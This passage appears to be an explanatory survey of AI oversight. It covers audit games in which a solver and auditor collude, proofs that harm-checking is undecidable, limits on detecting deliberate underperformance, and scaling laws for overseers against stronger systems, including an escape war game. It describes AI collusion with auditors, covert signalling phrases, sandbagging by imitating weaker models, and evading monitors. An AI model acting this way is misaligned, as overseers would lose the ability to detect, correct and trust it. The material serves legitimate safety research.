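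The revelation principle does not solve this problem. It states that if some set of rules produces a certain outcome in equilibrium, the designer can get the same outcome by asking the agents to report what they know, under rules that make honesty an equilibrium. This simplifies the search for good rules, but it does not rule out dishonest equilibria under those same rules. It also assumes that the designer can commit to how it will use the reports, which is hard for a developer that could later retrain a system because of an honest admission.

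If the reviewers care only about their pay, no rules based on their reports alone can guarantee that safe code is released and unsafe code is blocked. The reviewers' preferences are the same whether the code is safe or unsafe, so any set of rules has the same equilibria in both cases. Rules that always led to the release of safe code would therefore also have an equilibrium in which unsafe code is released. The economist Eric Maskin developed a general version of this argument in 1977.

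The developer therefore has to tie pay to something that depends on the truth. Suppose a person checks 5 per cent of the code and fines a reviewer 25 for a false report. A reviewer who joins the other in calling unsafe code safe now earns 1 − 0.05 × 25 = −0.25 on average, while an honest one earns at least 0. Honesty is best whatever the other reviewer does, so every equilibrium is honest. This result depends on accurate checks. If they catch only 80 per cent of false reports and wrongly condemn 10 per cent of honest ones, a reviewer earns 0 by lying with the other and −0.125 by objecting alone, so lying together is an equilibrium again.

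### A cycle that never settles

In the audit game's only equilibrium, 60 per cent of answers are aligned and the auditor checks 20 per cent. Training usually starts somewhere else. Replicator dynamics are a standard model of gradual learning, in which a strategy spreads faster the more its payoff exceeds the player's average. If *x* is the aligned share and *y* is the audited share, the two players' margins from the audit game give

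rate of change of *x* = *x*(1 − *x*)(5*y* − 1)

rate of change of *y* = *y*(1 − *y*)(3 − 5*x*).

As both shares change, one quantity stays constant:

*H* = 3 ln *x* + 2 ln(1 − *x*) + ln *y* + 4 ln(1 − *y*).

The solver's learning changes *H* at the rate (3 − 5*x*)(5*y* − 1) and the auditor's learning changes it at the rate (3 − 5*x*)(1 − 5*y*), so the two changes always cancel.

*H* reaches its maximum of about −5.87 at the equilibrium, and each lower value corresponds to a closed loop around that point. Training that starts on a loop stays on it and never reaches the equilibrium. For example, starting with 60 per cent aligned and 40 per cent audited gives *H* ≈ −6.32 and the following cycle.

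| Stage | Aligned | Audited | Misaligned and missed, per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits at their peak | 60% | 40% | 24 |
| Alignment at its peak | 79% | 20% | 17 |
| Audits at their lowest | 60% | 7% | 37 |
| Alignment at its lowest | 39% | 20% | 49 |

The solver and auditor keep reversing course for the same reasons that no pair of fixed habits was an equilibrium.

Averages over a full cycle match the equilibrium exactly. The logarithm of the odds that an answer is aligned changes at the rate 5*y* − 1. Since the odds return to their starting value at the end of each cycle, 5*y* − 1 must average zero, so *y* averages 20 per cent. Similar calculations show that, on average, 60 per cent of answers are aligned and 32 errors are missed per 100 answers. An overseer who looked only at long-run averages would therefore not notice the cycle.

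Starting with more aligned answers can lead to a larger swing later. If training begins with 99 per cent of answers aligned and 5 per cent audited, the aligned share eventually falls to about 4 per cent. *H* stays constant over time, but the lowest aligned share it allows depends on the starting point.

Biologists studied the same mathematics in the "battle of the sexes", Richard Dawkins's model in which males are faithful or philandering and females are coy or fast. *Evolutionary dynamics for bimatrix games* (Hofbauer, 1996) gives the general formula for *H* in games with two strategies on each side. *The "Battle of the Sexes"* (Maynard Smith and Hofbauer, 1986) notes that the equilibrium is the time average of every cycle.

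Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that cycling also occurs under learning rules other than replicator dynamics. In a two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses every strategy, almost every path under their family of learning rules returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. This holds even if the two players use different rules within the family.

The result still applies to the audit game, even though that game is not zero-sum. If we add 2 to the solver's payoff whenever an audit happens and 1 to the auditor's payoff whenever an answer is aligned, their payoffs add up to the same total in every case. Neither addition depends on the recipient's own choice, so neither affects what the players learn.

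A fixed audit rate stops the cycle. If the developer holds the rate at 21 per cent, the aligned share rises continuously. This continuous rise is a more useful invariant than *H*, but it is slow because the solver's margin is only 0.05. Going from 60 to 99 per cent aligned takes about 84 units of time, compared with about 4 at an audit rate of 40 per cent. A small cycle around the equilibrium takes about 6 units. An overseer with a limited training run may therefore need a rate well above the deterrence threshold.

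### Learning in separate steps

Neural networks learn in discrete updates, so *H* no longer stays constant. In multiplicative weights, a common discrete version of replicator dynamics, each step follows a straight line where the continuous path would curve, so play drifts away from the equilibrium. With a step size of 0.1, a small deviation from the audit game's equilibrium doubles in about 145 steps, or a little over two cycles.

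Cheung and Piliouras (2020), in *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism*, prove that this drift is a general feature of two-player zero-sum games, apart from trivial ones. Tiny differences in the starting point grow exponentially, so nobody can predict the path for long. However close to equilibrium training starts, a tiny change in the starting point can be enough to move play outside the range an overseer finds acceptable, such as 50 to 70 per cent aligned and 10 to 30 per cent audited.

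Play also keeps returning to extremes in which each player uses almost only one strategy for a long time. In the audit game, this can mean a long period with almost no audits. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) finds that when players learn from random samples, actual play also concentrates near fixed choices, even in games where the equilibrium requires randomising.

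Other learning rules behave differently. Hofbauer proposes that the players take turns, with the second responding to the first player's new strategy. In simulations of the battle of the sexes, play under this rule appeared to follow closed loops. Agarwal and colleagues also trained their solver and auditor in turns, but each turn involved 75 updates, so the result for small alternating steps may not apply. One variant of replicator dynamics does converge to equilibrium in zero-sum games. It divides each player's rate of change by the sum of that player's average payoff and a constant.

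Optimistic learning also converges in zero-sum games with a single equilibrium. It counts the latest result twice, as a forecast of the next one, which corrects for the outward drift. But Cheung and Piliouras find that in coordination games, where both players receive the same payoff, optimistic learning is chaotic while ordinary multiplicative weights is not. A developer therefore cannot choose a learning rule for its stability without knowing what kind of game the systems are playing. *The Oversight Game*, for example, uses a shared reward in its experiments, which makes the game in them a coordination game.

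Adding a third player can also remove the stability. Dagan and colleagues prove that optimistic learning with small enough steps keeps each player's total regret below a fixed limit in any two-player game. They also construct three-player games in which one player's regret grows in every round. Two players fall into a cycle that repeats every four rounds, while the third keeps predicting that each round will resemble the last. These games are artificial and need many actions per player, but they show that a guarantee for an AI and its auditor may not hold once a user or regulator is learning too.

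Low regret does ensure that the long-run record of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint behaviour in which no player would have done better by sticking to one fixed action throughout. This condition is much weaker than Nash equilibrium. Mertikopoulos and colleagues cite an example of such a pattern made up entirely of strategies that are worse than some alternative whatever the others do. A safety property that holds in every Nash equilibrium may therefore fail in the patterns that learning is guaranteed to reach.

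Agarwal and colleagues change the rewards during training to try to keep the solver and auditor near a point where answers are aligned and audits are rare. This point is not an equilibrium under any of the fixed rewards they consider. The method relies on the models adapting slowly enough for the designer to respond, and their single run cannot establish that the system would stay near that point.

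### Collusion in repeated play

So far, the players have responded to current payoffs without considering how their choices affect later rounds. If they plan ahead, they can reward each other for cooperating and punish each other for stopping. By the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than its security level. The theorem applies if they can observe past play well enough and do not know when the game will end.

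If we set the payoff from an unaudited aligned answer in the audit game to 0, the solver can guarantee itself 0 by always giving aligned answers, and the auditor can guarantee itself 0 by never auditing. Both also average 0 in the mixed equilibrium, so any arrangement that gives both a higher average payoff may be collusion.

Suppose the solver misbehaves every time, while the auditor ignores nine answers and catches the tenth. Over ten answers, the solver gains 1 nine times and loses 4 once, for a total of 5. The auditor gains 3 from its one catch. Both do better than in the equilibrium, but the auditor now misses 90 misaligned answers per 100 instead of 32. It would still have a steady record of genuine catches.

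Both players keep to the arrangement because breaking it would return them to the mixed equilibrium. An auditor that catches an extra answer gains 3 at once but averages 0 afterwards. A solver that behaves on the tenth answer avoids losing 4 but gives up its later gains. Neither does better by breaking the arrangement if each answer counts at least about 0.93 times as much as the one before.

Few invariants remain when every player adapts. The two security levels still hold, but they protect only the solver and the auditor, not the public. An average of 60 per cent aligned answers is no longer guaranteed, because some equilibria of repeated play have no aligned answers.

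The theorem shows that collusion is possible, not that training will produce it. If training rewards a model for each answer separately, the model gets no credit for giving up a catch now in return for later ones. Collusion also breaks down if both players know which answer is the last. They have no reason to cooperate on that answer, so they have none on the one before it, and so on back to the start.

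### Making collusion harder

One remedy is to rotate auditors, so that neither side can count on future cooperation. If a new auditor that knows nothing of the arrangement has a 10 per cent chance of taking over after each answer, each answer counts at most 0.9 times as much as the one before. This breaks the arrangement described above, although one in which the auditor catches every seventh answer would still just hold. Rotation also depends on the new auditor not cooperating in the same way. A copy of the old auditor may follow the same pattern without having to learn it.

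The auditor has a more direct motive to stay silent if the developer gives it and the solver a shared bonus for each answer that passes. Rewarding the auditor only for its own work removes this motive. But the solver and auditor in the example already had separate rewards, and the solver still got the auditor to stay silent by letting the auditor catch it occasionally in return.

Limiting communication makes it harder for the models to agree on a pattern or notice when one of them breaks it. A developer can block messages between the models, shuffle the answers and delay the results of audits. But an auditor has to read the solver's work, so the work can carry a signal. For example, the solver could put a certain phrase in the answers it is willing to have caught. Even without a signal, two models could follow the one-in-ten pattern by counting.

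With more auditors, more of them have to stay silent for collusion to succeed. But Agarwal and colleagues warn that auditors may each leave the work to the others or copy one another's false alarms. Extra auditors also help little if they are all copies of a model that has learned to collude.

Independent random review can remove the gain that the colluders would share. In the protocol of Agarwal and colleagues, a judge reviews every flagged answer and a random share of the rest, so that share is the minimum review rate. If it is above the deterrence threshold and the judge is reliable, the solver cannot gain from misconduct, no matter which answers go unflagged, unless it has some other source of reward.

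Random review also lets the developer estimate how many answers are wrong, even if the auditor is dishonest. If the judge reviews a random 5 per cent of unflagged answers, each one reviewed stands for 20. Suppose 400 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the auditor flags 300 of them. The judge finds about 5 of the other 100, and each counts as 20, so the estimate is about 300 + 100 = 400. If the auditor flags nothing, the judge finds about 20 errors, which again gives about 400. On average, the estimate equals the number of answers the judge would call wrong, though chance will often move it by 40 or more.

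The minimum review rate does not guarantee deterrence if the judge makes mistakes. Suppose the judge condemns 80 per cent of the wrong answers it reviews and 10 per cent of the right ones, and the random review rate is 30 per cent. If the auditor flags nothing, misconduct raises the solver's expected penalty by 5 × 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 1.05, slightly more than the 1 it gains. If the auditor instead flags every right answer and no wrong ones, the judge reviews every right answer but still only 30 per cent of wrong ones. Misconduct then raises the expected penalty by only 5 × (0.3 × 0.8 − 0.1) = 0.7, which is too little to deter the solver. An auditor can therefore help a dishonest solver more by flagging right answers than by flagging nothing.

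## What can no overseer establish about a more capable system?

Random review makes collusion harder, but it still needs a judge who can recognise a wrong answer. If a system is more capable than every available judge, changing the incentives may not be enough. Mathematicians and computer scientists have proved several limits on oversight that hold for any design of the game.

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys dozens of such theorems and traces most of them to a mismatch in size, such as between a finite set of observations and an infinite range of possible explanations. Four kinds of limit matter most for oversight. Some questions have no algorithm that always answers them, some differences between systems leave no trace in behaviour, reaching agreement sometimes takes too much communication, and some checks take too much computing. Each theorem depends on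 assumptions, and a developer can sometimes avoid those assumptions.

### Questions that no algorithm can always answer

A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no single algorithm answers it correctly in every case. In 1936, Alan Turing proved this of the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. If an algorithm could always predict the answer, a programmer could write a program that looks up the prediction about itself and does the opposite, making the prediction wrong.

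Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, prove the same about harm. They imagine a checker that can predict whether any given program will harm people. To find out whether some program *T* halts, a programmer could then write a new program with two steps:

1. Run *T* in isolation, where it cannot affect anything.
2. Do something harmful.

The new program reaches the second step only if *T* halts, so it harms people exactly when *T* halts. A perfect harm checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

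Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Properties of the code itself, such as its length, can still be easy to check.

Even a short program can be hard to judge. For example, a program could search for whole numbers that violate Fermat's Last Theorem and delete the user's files if it finds any. This program is harmless because the theorem is true, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove it.

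Alfonseca and colleagues apply their result to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human. They assume that such a system could run any program on any input and has at least one way to harm people. They conclude that no algorithm can contain every such system. An overseer that blocked everything would prevent all harm, but it would not meet their definition of containment, which also requires letting harmless programs run.

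### Systems designed to be checked

In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), CSER, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, objects that an overseer rarely needs to judge every possible program. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, engineers have verified particular programs as complex as an operating system. CSER also argues that developers could build a highly capable AI that does not run arbitrary programs.

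Verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that it would be enough for a system that tackles epidemics or climate change, which they think would need to be much more general. They accept that approximate checks are possible, with an error rate that can be very small but never zero.

A checker can avoid wrong verdicts by leaving some cases undecided. It can then be right whenever it calls a program safe, although it will fail to certify some safe programs. In proof-carrying code, for example, the system has to supply a proof that its next action is safe, and the overseer only checks the proof, which is usually much easier than finding one. The system cannot take a safe action if the proof is too long or too hard to find.

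A time limit removes undecidability. If a program has to stop within a million steps, an overseer can run it and observe the result. But checking its behaviour on every input may still be impractical, since there are 10⁸⁰ possible 40-character messages using a set of 100 characters. Random testing requires less computation and can reveal common failures if the system cannot recognise the tests, but it provides little assurance about rare ones.

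The overseer also has to choose tests unpredictably. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) proves that for any finite set of tests fixed in advance, some system passes them all and misbehaves on every other input. The proof builds that system around a known list of tests, so it does not apply to tests the overseer draws at random after the system is built.

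In 2025, Melo and colleagues proposed building AI only from programs that always halt. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an overseer could, in principle, check one fixed, finite system exhaustively. But a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 implies that no algorithm can check a safety property across all possible finite systems. This limit matters if an overseer wants one method that covers every form a system might later take. An overseer who checks each new version separately does not need such a method, but must repeat the work each time.

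### Who checks the supervisor?

Some systems may rewrite their own code, so a safe version could produce an unsafe one. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can decide, for every system, whether a rewrite will preserve its safety. This follows from Rice's theorem, because preserving safety is a property of the program's behaviour.

The proof needs a rewriting process that makes at least one safe system unsafe. It also assumes that two programs that behave the same but have different code will still behave the same after both are rewritten. Real software may not meet this condition.

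Gumbau Mezquita argues that having a second AI supervise the first, a third supervise the second, and so on cannot guarantee that the first will be reliable. A supervisor that can analyse anything a general system might do must be general too, so its own future reliability is also undecidable. With five supervisors, the guarantee depends on the fifth, which nobody has certified, and if a sixth were added to supervise it, the sixth would be uncertified too.

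This argument has two gaps. Undecidability rules out an algorithm that works for all supervisors, but engineers may still be able to prove that a particular supervisor is reliable. The theorem also assumes that every supervisor rewrites itself. A supervisor may need to be general to understand a general system, but it does not need to change its own code. A developer could freeze its code or allow only a short list of approved changes. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem may not apply to such a restricted system, which is less able to improve itself.

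A developer can also check each new version before it runs, which causes delays. If a system rewrites itself every hour and keeps working during each 20-minute check, it runs unchecked for a third of the time.

### What an overseer can tell apart

Developers often want to show that a system lacks a dangerous ability. A good test result can show that a system has an ability, but a poor result may only mean that the system did not use it. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) explains part of this problem in terms of what the overseer can perceive.

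Mahran describes each agent by which inputs it can tell apart. Inputs that look identical to the agent belong to the same group, and the groups form a partition of all possible inputs. One agent is at least as sharp as another if it can distinguish every pair of inputs that the other can. Mahran assumes that an agent's reply depends only on what it perceives in the current input, so the agent has no memory of earlier tests.

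This example is a smaller version of one from Mahran. An overseer sends a system a worked solution to a math problem. The reasoning is either valid or flawed, and the final answer is either 3 or 8, so there are four possible inputs. The overseer reads only final answers. The system passes what Mahran calls an echo test if its reply looks the same to the overseer as the input did.

| Input | Overseer sees | System that notices everything but hides it | System that reads only the answer | System that reads the reasoning but mistakes 8 for 3 |
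|---|---|---|---|---|
| valid, 3 | 3 | valid, 3 | valid, 3 | valid, 3 |
| flawed, 3 | 3 | valid, 3 | valid, 3 | flawed, 3 |
| valid, 8 | 8 | valid, 8 | valid, 8 | valid, 3 |
| flawed, 8 | 8 | valid, 8 | valid, 8 | flawed, 3 |

The system that notices everything and the one that reads only the answer give the same replies and pass every test, so the overseer cannot tell which of them can spot flawed reasoning. The system that mistakes 8 for 3 fails twice, although it also notices flaws that the overseer cannot see.

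Mahran proves that this pattern is general. If a system is at least as sharp as its overseer, any inputs that look identical to the system also look identical to the overseer. The system can therefore work out what the overseer sees and pass as its peer by replying as though it saw no more than that.

If a system is coarser than the overseer somewhere, there are two inputs that the overseer can tell apart but the system cannot, so the system must give both the same reply. In an echo test, no reply is acceptable for both inputs, so the system must fail on at least one of them. A system that can tell the inputs apart can still ignore the difference and give both the same reply.

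Passing every echo test therefore shows that the system distinguishes at least as much as the overseer does, but sets no upper limit on what it can distinguish. Harder problems would not help the overseer in the example, who would still read only the final answers. Mahran proves that no test this overseer can grade would reveal more about what a system can distinguish.

This can also mislead an overseer who treats failure as a sign of hidden ability. In the example, the overseer would suspect the system that makes honest mistakes with the number 8 and clear the system that is hiding something. Mahran suggests that researchers testing a method for detecting concealment include honestly weak systems, to see how often the method wrongly flags them.

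The guarantee about weaker systems applies only if the overseer tests both of the inputs that the system confuses, and the overseer may never find them among billions of possibilities. Even then, a system that replies at random could pass on both inputs by luck, with a probability of at most one in four. If the overseer tests each input five times and the replies are independent, this probability falls below one in a thousand.

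Telling inputs apart is also not enough to do a task well. A program that copies its input passes every echo test without understanding anything.

### Underperforming on purpose

A system can, in principle, exactly copy the behaviour of any system no sharper than itself, including its mistakes. An overseer who sees only behaviour could not then tell the two apart, however sharp the overseer is, because their replies would be identical. More rounds of questions, or tests that adapt to earlier answers, would not help.

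Suppose a model scores 30 per cent on a test of dangerous chemistry. The score is consistent with a model that knows little chemistry and with one that knows a lot but imitates a weaker model. Anyone who argues from the test alone that the model is safe therefore has to assume that it was cooperating.

An overseer cannot establish whether a model can distinguish two inputs just by asking it. A model that can distinguish them can report that it cannot and give both the same reply, and no test of its behaviour will disprove the report. An overseer who can distinguish the inputs can disprove the opposite false report, that the model distinguishes them when it actually confuses them.

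However, exact imitation may be very hard. The theorem shows that suitable replies exist, but it doesn't show that a system can work them out or has any reason to. The system needs to know how the weaker system would behave, including its mistakes. If the imitation is inexact, an overseer may notice a difference, but this is evidence of concealment only if the overseer knows how honest systems behave.

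Overseers can also change the system and test it again. Mahran discusses experiments in which Tice and colleagues added random noise to models' weights. When the models had instructions to underperform, noise raised their scores in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. The noise probably disrupted the underperformance before it damaged the underlying ability. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, and found that further training on a few good examples often restored the hidden ability.

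The theorem does not apply to these methods because they alter the model that was imitating a weaker system. They can reveal a hidden ability, but a lack of improvement does not prove that the model has none. Noise may damage the ability as soon as it disrupts the concealment, especially on tasks that need many layers of processing.

Probes of a model's internal state have a similar limit, because a probe can miss a distinction that the model makes.

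### When another monitor helps

A new monitor lets a group distinguish more only if it can tell apart two inputs that every existing monitor confuses. In the four-input example, a second monitor that reads only the reasoning would help, because the two monitors together can distinguish all four inputs and neither can alone. Ten more copies of the monitor that reads only the answers would not let the group distinguish any more, although averaging their verdicts could reduce random errors.

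With both monitors in place, a system that passes every test has shown that it can recognise flawed reasoning. If the system that hides this ability keeps replying "valid", it now fails on the two flawed solutions. But a system that could not read the reasoning would fail on the same two, so the overseer still cannot tell whether a failing system is hiding the ability or lacks it.

A monitor can also check a system's account of its own conduct against evidence from other sources. Suppose an agent reports on its work, and a log that it cannot alter records which files it changed but not what it changed in them. If the agent claims that it left one of those files alone, the log will contradict the claim. The agent can still misreport which line it changed, because the log would be the same either way.

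Mahran proves that, in general, if an overseer compares sources of evidence and a system controls one but cannot influence the others, the system can hide exactly those differences that no other source would reveal. Asking the system for a longer explanation would not add an independent source, because the system controls that too.

A model's written reasoning is harder to classify, because the model produces it together with its answer. If the model changes its reasoning to hide something, its answer may also change, and a mismatch between the two could reveal that it did so.

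### How much communication agreement takes

Even if an AI hides nothing, people still have to convey what they want from it. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, calculates how much information people and AI systems must exchange to agree on a set of objectives. The calculation uses these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *M* | number of objectives, such as honesty or privacy |
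| *N* | number of agents, including people and AI systems |
| *D* | number of situations that an objective has to score |
| *ε* | largest acceptable difference between two agents' expected scores |
| *δ* | acceptable chance of exceeding that difference |

Each objective gives every situation a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different information and possibly different beliefs, then exchange messages until their expected scores are close enough. In the worst case, the number of bits they must exchange is at least proportional to

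*M* × *N*² × log(1/*ε*).

This holds even if every agent is perfectly rational and has unlimited computing power. The *N*² in the bound comes from counting every pair of agents.

An earlier version of the work, Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, proves the bound by counting messages. Suppose one person knows the right score for an objective, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. An AI has to get within 0.01 of it at least 95 per cent of the time. Each possible message leads the AI to one estimate, which is close enough for a range of scores 0.02 wide. Covering 95 per cent of the scores therefore takes at least 0.95/0.02 = 47.5 messages to choose from, so 48 in practice. The general formula for two agents is

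bits per objective ≥ log₂((1 − *δ*)/(2*ε*)),

which is about 5.6 here.

For a thousand unrelated objectives, the total is about 5,600 bits, or roughly 700 characters of plain text. Greater precision requires little extra information, since halving *ε* adds only one bit per objective. The bound becomes hard to meet when the number of objectives is enormous. If a trillion situations each needed a separate objective, people would have to provide about 700 gigabytes of information.

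Nayebi derives a higher bound for a narrower class of methods, in which each bit can change beliefs only by a limited factor and the agents first reconcile their starting beliefs. The log(1/*ε*) in the general bound becomes *Dν* + log(1/*ε*), where *D* is the number of possible situations and *ν* measures how far apart the starting beliefs are. If 30 yes-or-no features describe each situation, *D* is about a billion. With *ν* = 0.1, the bound is on the order of 100 million bits per objective, even for two agents.

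Rational agents can still always reach agreement by a method Nayebi gives, which takes at most on the order of *MN*²*D* + *M*³*N*⁷/(*ε*²*δ*²) messages. The limit is therefore on how much communication agreement takes for the least favourable objectives. Many real objectives overlap, so a person who explains why privacy matters in medicine has also conveyed something about privacy in banking. A model's training data may already supply much of the information too. The bound still holds, because the information has to come from somewhere, but the training data could greatly reduce what an overseer has to add.

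Nayebi recommends agreeing on a small set of objectives and focusing on situations where safety is most at stake. Random sampling tends to miss such situations if they are rare. If a dangerous situation occurs once in a million cases, 100,000 random samples have about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. An overseer would need about 3 million samples to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

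The model also assumes that the agents report their beliefs sincerely. An AI could agree with people about every objective and then act on different ones, so people would still need to check its conduct after reaching agreement.

### Checks that take too much computing

An overseer may have a method that always works but takes too long to use. Gumbau Mezquita argues that checking one fixed, finite system can be as hard as any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that debate can settle in theory. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems have no efficient solution, but this is unproven. If they are right, no efficient method can check every such system. Gumbau Mezquita also claims that any method must take at least exponential time, but this does not follow from the same assumption.

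Filters that screen requests to an AI model face a related limit. A time-lock puzzle hides a message from anyone who cannot spend a set amount of computing time on it. Cryptographers have proved that if such puzzles exist, then for some models no filter much weaker than the model can block every harmful request while letting harmless ones through. A developer can give the filter as much computing time as the model, but this makes the filter more expensive to run. The obfuscated arguments that can defeat debate exploit a similar gap between what a dishonest debater can claim and what its opponent has time to check.

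A proof that P = NP would undermine the filtering result by breaking time-lock puzzles, but whether P equals NP is still an open question.

### Which limits need a capability gap?

Only the filtering result requires the overseer to have less power than the system. A harm checker must fail on some programs even if it is far more capable than they are. Nayebi's bound would apply to two people of equal ability who had different information. A perfect imitation of a weaker system would fool even an overseer more capable than the imitator.

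The results on undecidability, communication and filtering are worst-case limits. They show that the overseer fails on some program, set of objectives or model, but a developer may be able to choose a system that the overseer can check. The limit on proving that a system lacks an ability is harder to avoid, because it applies to every behavioural test and to any system that can imitate a weaker one well enough.

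The capability gap still affects how much these limits matter. A weak model may be unable to work out which mistakes an even weaker model would make, while a more capable model may imitate that weaker model convincingly. Researchers have to measure how often overseers fail at a given gap, because none of these theorems provides a rate.

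## How fast does oversight weaken as the capability gap grows?

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let a weaker overseer reliably supervise a stronger system. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how often overseers fail at a given capability gap. They had language models play games in which one model tries to evade oversight and another, usually weaker, tries to stop it. They also examined whether a chain of overseers, each somewhat more capable than the last, does better than a single one.

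### Rating overseers like chess players

Chess players use Elo ratings, which turn the gap between two players' ratings into a probability of winning. If an overseer has rating *G* and the system it oversees has rating *H*, the overseer succeeds with probability

1/(1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

An overseer with the same rating as the system it oversees succeeds 50 per cent of the time. Its success rate falls to 24 per cent when it is 200 points behind, 9 per cent at 400 points and 1 per cent at 800. To succeed 99 per cent of the time, an overseer needs a lead of about 800 points. To fail only once in 100,000 attempts, it needs a lead of about 2,000.

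Engels and colleagues gave each model a general rating and two ratings for each game. The general rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The game ratings measure how well the model plays as the overseer and as the system trying to evade oversight.

They expected skill at a game to depend on general ability in three stages. Below some level, a model cannot play at all, so small improvements make no difference. Above that level, its game rating rises linearly with general ability. Once it plays as well as possible, as people can at noughts and crosses, further ability adds nothing. All three stages appeared when models wrote programs to play a simple counting game.

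The slope of the middle stage shows how much general ability helps in the game. A model that gains 100 general points gains 100 points in the game if the slope is 1, and 50 if it is 0.5. If both sides improve equally in general ability, oversight gets easier when the overseers have the steeper slope, and harder when the other side does.

### Success in four games

Engels and colleagues used four games. In Mafia, five villagers talk and vote to identify a hidden opponent. In debate, the judge is the overseer. In code inspection, the overseer looks for a flaw another model has hidden in a program. In the war game, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates and decides whether the escape worked.

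| Game | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | judges improve, debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Mafia | both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Code inspection | both sides improve, overseers more slowly | 10.0% |
| War game | monitors improve, escaping AIs barely do | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest success rate at this gap, but its judge does little better than guessing, since picking a side at random is right half the time. In the other games, random play almost never succeeds. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, the researchers' shorter account, reports that success falls quickly towards zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points, except in debate, where it levels off at about 50 per cent.

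In the war game, only the monitors clearly improved with general ability, but this did not guarantee good oversight, because weak monitors started so far behind that they still usually lost. In code inspection, more capable models succeeded more often at hiding flaws because more of their flaws worked as intended. A working flaw from a stronger model was no more likely to escape notice than one from a weaker model. The decline in oversight in that game therefore partly reflects better programming rather than better deception.

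### A chain of overseers

A trusted model could oversee a slightly stronger model instead of a much stronger one directly. If that succeeds, the slightly stronger model oversees the next one, and so on. Smaller gaps make each step easier, but every step has to succeed.

Suppose the final system is 400 general points above the first overseer, and both slopes are 1. The task gap is the final system's rating at evading oversight minus the first overseer's rating at preventing it. With *n* equal steps, the chain succeeds with probability

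[1 + 10^((task gap − 400 + 400/*n*)/400)]^(−*n*).

| Steps | Task gap of 400 | Task gap of 200 | Task gap of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 24% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 25% | 58% |
| 3 | 3% | 21% | 56% |
| 4 | 2% | 17% | 52% |

When the task gap is 400, the task favours neither side, so an overseer would succeed half the time against a system as capable as itself. Each step in the chain is harder because the overseen system is stronger than its overseer. With two steps, each succeeds 24 per cent of the time, so the whole chain succeeds only 6 per cent of the time, which is worse than overseeing the final system directly.

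When the task gap is zero, an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable system. With two steps, each succeeds about 76 per cent of the time, so the chain succeeds about 58 per cent of the time (0.76 × 0.76). Adding steps makes each one easier, but even an overseer facing its equal would fail 9 per cent of the time, so a chain of 20 steps would succeed only about 12 per cent of the time.

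Chains therefore help only where the task gives the overseer a substantial advantage. With a general gap of 400 points, two steps beat one only if the task gap is below about 226 points. On such a task, the overseer would lead a system of equal general ability by at least about 174 points.

When the slopes are unequal, the advantage changes from one step to the next. In debate, Mafia and the war game, where overseers gain more from general ability than the systems they oversee, the best number of steps rises with the gap. In code inspection, two steps are best for mid-sized gaps and one step is best for larger ones. The success rates in the earlier table already assume the best number of steps, so adding steps would not raise them.

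A developer may also need a new chain for each generation of systems. If each chain has a 5 per cent chance of failing and one failure means permanent loss of control, the chance of keeping control falls below half after 14 generations.

### How far the estimates reach

Engels and colleagues tested 14 models in early 2025, the strongest of which was a version of GPT-4o. The models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, so the estimates for a 400-point gap extend straight lines beyond the data. Oversight would weaken faster than estimated if overseers reached the limit of their skill first, and more slowly if the overseen systems did. The general ratings are also imperfect, because people may vote for a pleasant answer over a more capable one.

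The models attempted deception because the researchers told them to. A model whose training had rewarded deception might be better at it or behave differently. The war game is a particularly weak guide to real escapes, since a model only had to describe a plan that the narrator found convincing. The game may overstate the danger if those plans would fail in practice.

The chain calculation also assumes that steps succeed or fail independently. Without that assumption, the example's two steps, which each succeed 76 per cent of the time, could give a chain success rate anywhere from 52 to 76 per cent, depending on how often both steps fail together. More basically, the calculation assumes that successful oversight makes a system trustworthy enough to oversee the next one. Catching a model's misconduct in one game does not show that the model can be trusted as an overseer, and the study did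 not train any model through such a chain.

The percentages are therefore poor forecasts for the systems of late 2026. The chain formula is more useful because it shows that, before relying on a chain, a developer would have to measure how each side's skill rises with general ability and which side has the advantage when they are equally capable.

### Weak monitors and weak teachers

METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) measures the capability gap by comparing models' time horizons. A model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. In the tests, an agent tried to complete a hidden side task while another model monitored it. When the monitor could not see the agent's reasoning, the ratio between their time horizons seemed to predict how often the agent completed the side task unnoticed. If this pattern holds generally,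 a one-hour monitor watching a four-hour agent would do about as well as an eight-hour monitor watching a 32-hour agent.

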